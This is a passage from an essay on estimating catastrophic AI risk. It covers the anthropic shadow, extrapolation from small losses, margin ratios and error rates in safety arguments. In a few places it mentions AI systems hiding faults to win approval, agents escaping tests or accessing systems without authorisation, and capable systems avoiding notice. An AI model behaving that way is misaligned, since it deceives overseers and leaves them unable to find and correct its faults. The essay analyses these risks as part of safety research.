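John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, considers when this kind of learning fails in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Designers who learn by trial and error have to build something, notice what is wrong with it and try again. They get no second try if AI becomes powerful too suddenly, and they may never notice the fault if the system hides it or if they don't know what to look for. Wentworth thinks that training a system on human approval makes this worse, since the system can win approval by concealing a problem as well as by solving it. He also thinks that humanity will probably survive if trial and error works, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

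The incidents of 2026 partly support each view. Agents misbehaved visibly while people could still stop them, as Christiano would hope. But OpenAI took 55 days to stop its tests after the first unauthorised access. If effective compute doubles every two months, the central estimate for Anthropic's recent pace, it nearly doubles in that time. Gradual progress helps only if developers find and repair faults faster than their systems change.

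Christiano's argument is strongest for faults that weak systems already have, such as ignoring an instruction to stay inside a test. Wentworth's is strongest for faults that appear only when a system can hide them or get away with them, and nobody knows which kind would cause a catastrophe.

### The anthropic shadow

People can only find themselves in a history that they survived, and some researchers think this makes our survival so far unreliable evidence of safety.

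Suppose a thousand planets each have a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and an eruption kills all observers 90 percent of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, 50 still have observers. That leaves 550 planets where someone can examine the geological record, and on only 50 of them, or 9 percent, will that person find an eruption. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, write the general formula as

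share of survivors who find a catastrophe = PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

where P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that observers survive it. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the result is 1/11, or about 0.09. They conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times the one that survivors infer. If the catastrophe always kills everyone, survivors will find no trace of it however common it is, so they should have no confidence at all in estimates based on history.

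The philosopher Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this leaves out half the evidence, because survivors know that they survived as well as how many eruptions they can see. Suppose the survivors on one planet have been through 11 periods and find exactly one eruption. The table compares a dangerous planet, with a 50 percent chance of an eruption per period, and a safer one, with a 1 in 11 chance. On both, an eruption is fatal 90 percent of the time.

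| | Dangerous planet | Safer planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Survivors on the dangerous planet are about four times as likely to find just one eruption, the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But the dangerous planet is about 280 times less likely to have survivors. Together, these facts favour the safer planet by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 coin flips would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by exactly the same amount. Thomas concludes that survivors can take the observed frequency roughly at face value, as long as the record is long enough.

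Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth. She would exist whatever happened here, so she could have observed any outcome, and she would treat the Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same geological record knows only one thing that she doesn't, that he is the Earthling, and Thomas can't see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier criticism, uses a similar analogy of a planet where the sky tends to stay blue only if catastrophes have been rare. A blue sky there adds nothing to what the historical record already shows.

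Thomas expects one step to remain controversial. Under some theories of probability, people should reason as though they did not yet know who they were, so the number of observers in each possible world can affect the odds. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such an exotic starting point. Defenders of the shadow may well disagree, but given the arithmetic above, the burden of proof is on them.

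If Thomas is right, a long record can set an allowance for unknown hazards even if it contains no losses. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting so long would be about 1 in 500 million. Ord puts the natural risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century, while the 3/n rule gives a more cautious limit of 1 in 670. Both limits cover undiscovered natural hazards, because those would have killed people just the same.

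The argument requires a hazard that has stayed roughly constant, but AI's record covers only a few years of rapid change. Even if ten generations of AI models counted as identical trials, surviving them would rule out only a risk above 26 percent per generation. That record is too short to give much reassurance, whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow.

### Extrapolating from small losses

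Analysts who can't observe the largest losses might still estimate them from smaller ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends a related check. If an estimate of catastrophic risk also predicts how often lesser disasters should happen, analysts can compare that prediction with how often such disasters do happen.

For many kinds of loss, the number of accidents falls off steadily with cost. Suppose ten AI accidents a year cost more than $10 million, and the number costing more than x dollars is

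10 × (x / 10 million)^(−a),

where a larger a means that big losses are rarer. An accident costing $100 trillion is ten million times the size of the smallest ones in the record. If a is 1, such an accident happens about once in a million years. If a is 0.5, it happens about once in 300 years.

More data would narrow the range slowly. If analysts estimated a at 0.75 from 100 accidents, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.9, which would put the frequency of the $100 trillion accident anywhere between once in 1,600 years and once in 200,000 years. This calculation also assumes that one curve describes both the small accidents and the huge one.

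The assumption holds only where small and large losses share a mechanism. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. They could suspect this without any human deaths because the two viruses are alike in the relevant way.

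Measurements of small effects can fail to predict large ones when the two have different mechanisms. At the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, engineers could have measured the slight bending caused by steady winds for decades without learning how large the oscillations would become in a moderate wind.

AI may resemble either case. An agent that breaks out of a test to improve its score uses some of the skills that a hostile system would need. But a chatbot's wrong answers about refunds, which insurers can count, probably reveal very little about a loss of control. The record could even be falsely reassuring if capable systems caused fewer small accidents because they were better at avoiding notice.

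Researchers also struggle to model the extreme case. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, and identifies several properties, none of them redundant, that a model must have to provide evidence about it. An experiment small enough to be safe and simple enough to analyse could easily lack one of them.

### Borrowing a margin ratio

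Another substitute is to borrow the margin ratios that Benjamin and colleagues recommended for new rockets. A ratio of 4 would add 8 percentage points to a listed AI risk of 2 percent, for a total of 10 percent.

| Listed risk | Total with ratio 1 | Total with ratio 4 | Total with ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

The formula breaks down in the bottom right corner, where it gives a 100 percent chance of catastrophe. At the same ratio, any listed risk above 10 percent would give a probability above 100 percent. Benjamin and colleagues designed the formula for small risks. One fix is to treat a ratio of 9 as nine more independent hazards of the same size, which gives 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

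A bigger difficulty is estimating the listed risk itself. Benjamin and colleagues apply their ratios only where results from similar systems with long operating experience support the calculation, and AI has no such systems. For the Shuttle's 1982 estimate, which rested on judgement, even a ratio of 9 would have been far too small, because the estimate needed a ratio of at least 80.

Many published AI risk figures also do not come from a list of failures. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he reached a 10 percent risk for this century by combining a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity with a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. The 20 percent already covers every way of losing control, including ways nobody has thought of, so multiplying it by a margin ratio would count the unknown hazards twice.

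The ratio could still be useful for a developer's own calculation. If a company lists six ways that a model could escape and estimates the risk of each, its total omits everything else, as the Shuttle's assessments did. A ratio of 4 would be a better default than the implicit ratio of 0. But that ratio reflects how much rocket engineers overlooked, and they understood combustion much better than anyone understands why a large AI model behaves as it does.

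### The record of error in arguments

People make mistakes in safety arguments often enough to count them. Ord and colleagues build an allowance on that fact. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). In their example it is 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total comes to slightly more than 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

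"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred because his theory did not include the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where one man died. Scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. That success and the Castle Bravo error are about as close as nuclear weapons came to testing how far such calculations can be trusted.

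In an AI developer's argument, the theory might be that an AI's written reasoning reveals its intentions, the model might be that tests resemble real use, and the calculations would include the failure rates. If reviewers are 99 percent confident in the theory, 97 percent in the model given the theory, and 99 percent in the calculations, the argument has about a 95 percent chance of being sound (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99). The next table uses the remaining 5 percent and an assumed 2 percent chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

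| Risk claimed in the argument | Total risk | Total divided by claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 95 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10.4 | 0.96 |

With these numbers, the total cannot fall much below 1 in 1,000, however low the argument's own estimate is. The allowance makes the most difference for a company that calls catastrophe very unlikely. It barely changes an estimate of 10 percent, and can even lower it slightly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, so the formula would change many public estimates very little.

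The chance that an argument is flawed is the most promising quantity in this section to measure, because people find flaws and survive them. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Biomedical papers are a poor guide to the error rate of AI safety arguments, but developers now publish risk reports regularly, and outside reviewers could record how often a main argument turns out to be wrong. After a few years, those records would provide an error rate for AI safety arguments themselves.

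The best-known attempt to apply the idea comes from particle physics. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, far higher than the estimated risk.

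After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued that physicists had missed a flaw in their reasoning, and that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, for the same reason that produces the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. If Thomas is right, the correction was mistaken. Either way, capable people published an error about whether an experiment might destroy the world, and it took years for anyone to notice.

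Nobody has data on the last term, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A reviewer who put it at 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent would lower the floor in the table a hundredfold. Ord and colleagues avoid choosing a value by working backwards from an acceptable risk. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flawed argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They consider it too bold to assume so low a chance without a substantive argument. The legal analysis *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise attributes most of the upper bound on the collider's risk to the chance that its safety assessment is flawed, which a court can examine even if the judge can't follow the physics.

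The formula also applies to doubts about Ord and colleagues' own argument. If someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should accept a reported risk of 1 in a billion as it stands, the 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

Independent arguments reduce the allowance needed for flaws in any one of them. The collider's defenders argued that black holes should evaporate quickly; that if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays hitting the Earth would already have revealed them; and that if they were stable and neutral, dense stars would already have shown the damage. If two AI safety arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both are flawed only 1 time in 400. But if a fifth of the flaws are common to both, perhaps because both depend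 on the same tests, both are flawed about 1 time in 86.

### Ord's allowance for unforeseen risks

Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes "Something unforeseen", without a probability. Others have estimated one. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, an estimate reproduced in Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020). A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1 percent chance, also over a hundred years.

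| Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| AI | 10% | 0–10% |
| All other risks with an estimate, added together | 5.7% | 0.03% |
| Unforeseen divided by everything else | 0.2 | 0.01 to 3.3 |

The estimates for unforeseen risks differ by a factor of about 33. The bottom row gives a kind of margin ratio, and Ord's ratio is well below the minimum of 1 that Benjamin and colleagues recommend for any new system.

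Ord includes the category mainly because he thinks the scientists of 1930, if asked to list the existential risks of the following century, would have missed most of the ones in his book. Nobody had built an electronic computer by then, physicists did not discover fission until 1938, and genetic engineering came decades later. According to Dickens, Ord did not put the risk above 1 in 30 mainly because he expects people to work harder to prevent such catastrophes as they come to take them seriously.

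The example of 1930 could justify a far larger number. In Ord's table, asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and natural pandemics add up to about 0.02 percent, while nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI add up to about 13.5 percent. If the scientists of 1930 had listed only the first group, they would have needed a margin ratio of nearly 700. If they had also foreseen other environmental damage, the ratio would have been about 110. Benjamin and colleagues did the same exercise for the Shuttle, with the serious difference that they had two accidents in 135 flights to work from. None of Ord's catastrophes has happened, and every figure in the sum is his own judgement.

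Dickens suspects that the unforeseen risk may be higher than Ord thinks, because the most recently discovered risks look the most dangerous, though he is not more than 50 percent confident in this argument. Ord raised the opposite explanation, that new risks may look worse only because nobody has had time to rule them out. The risk from asteroids, for example, looked smaller once people considered how long humanity had gone without a fatal impact. Dickens finds this explanation less convincing because modern technology is so different from anything in the previous 2,000 centuries.

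One might also expect an unforeseen hazard that could end civilisation to have smaller versions that kill millions and occur more often. The absence of such events is some evidence for a lower estimate, but it is weak evidence about technologies that do not exist yet.

Stefan Schubert, commenting on Dickens's post, suggested that few risks may fall outside Ord's broad categories, but that people may still have missed particular ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Ord's 1 in 30 covers technologies and mechanisms outside his list, so his allowance for unforeseen ways that AI could go wrong is part of his 10 percent for AI. He has not estimated it separately.

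Neither of Ord's figures is calibrated. By the 3/n rule, people would need 90 centuries without a catastrophe to support a limit of 1 in 30 per century, and the hazards would have to stay the same throughout. A forecaster could show good judgement on questions that resolve, such as whether a rocket will fail, but that is evidence about how they handle familiar questions. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord asking readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise, and offering them as orders of magnitude.

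The 1 in 30 is reasonable in a weaker sense. Ord gives reasons that other people can attack, and any figure above zero is easier to defend than leaving the category out, which amounts to setting it at zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that decision-makers often have only contested expert judgements and can't avoid using them when doing nothing is also a choice. But Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent is reasonable in the same sense. An allowance like this can support a decision only if the decision is the same at both ends of the range. A government willing to accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would find that even the lower figure uses up the whole limit. One willing to accept 1 in 100 would find the lower figure within its limit and the higher figure above it.
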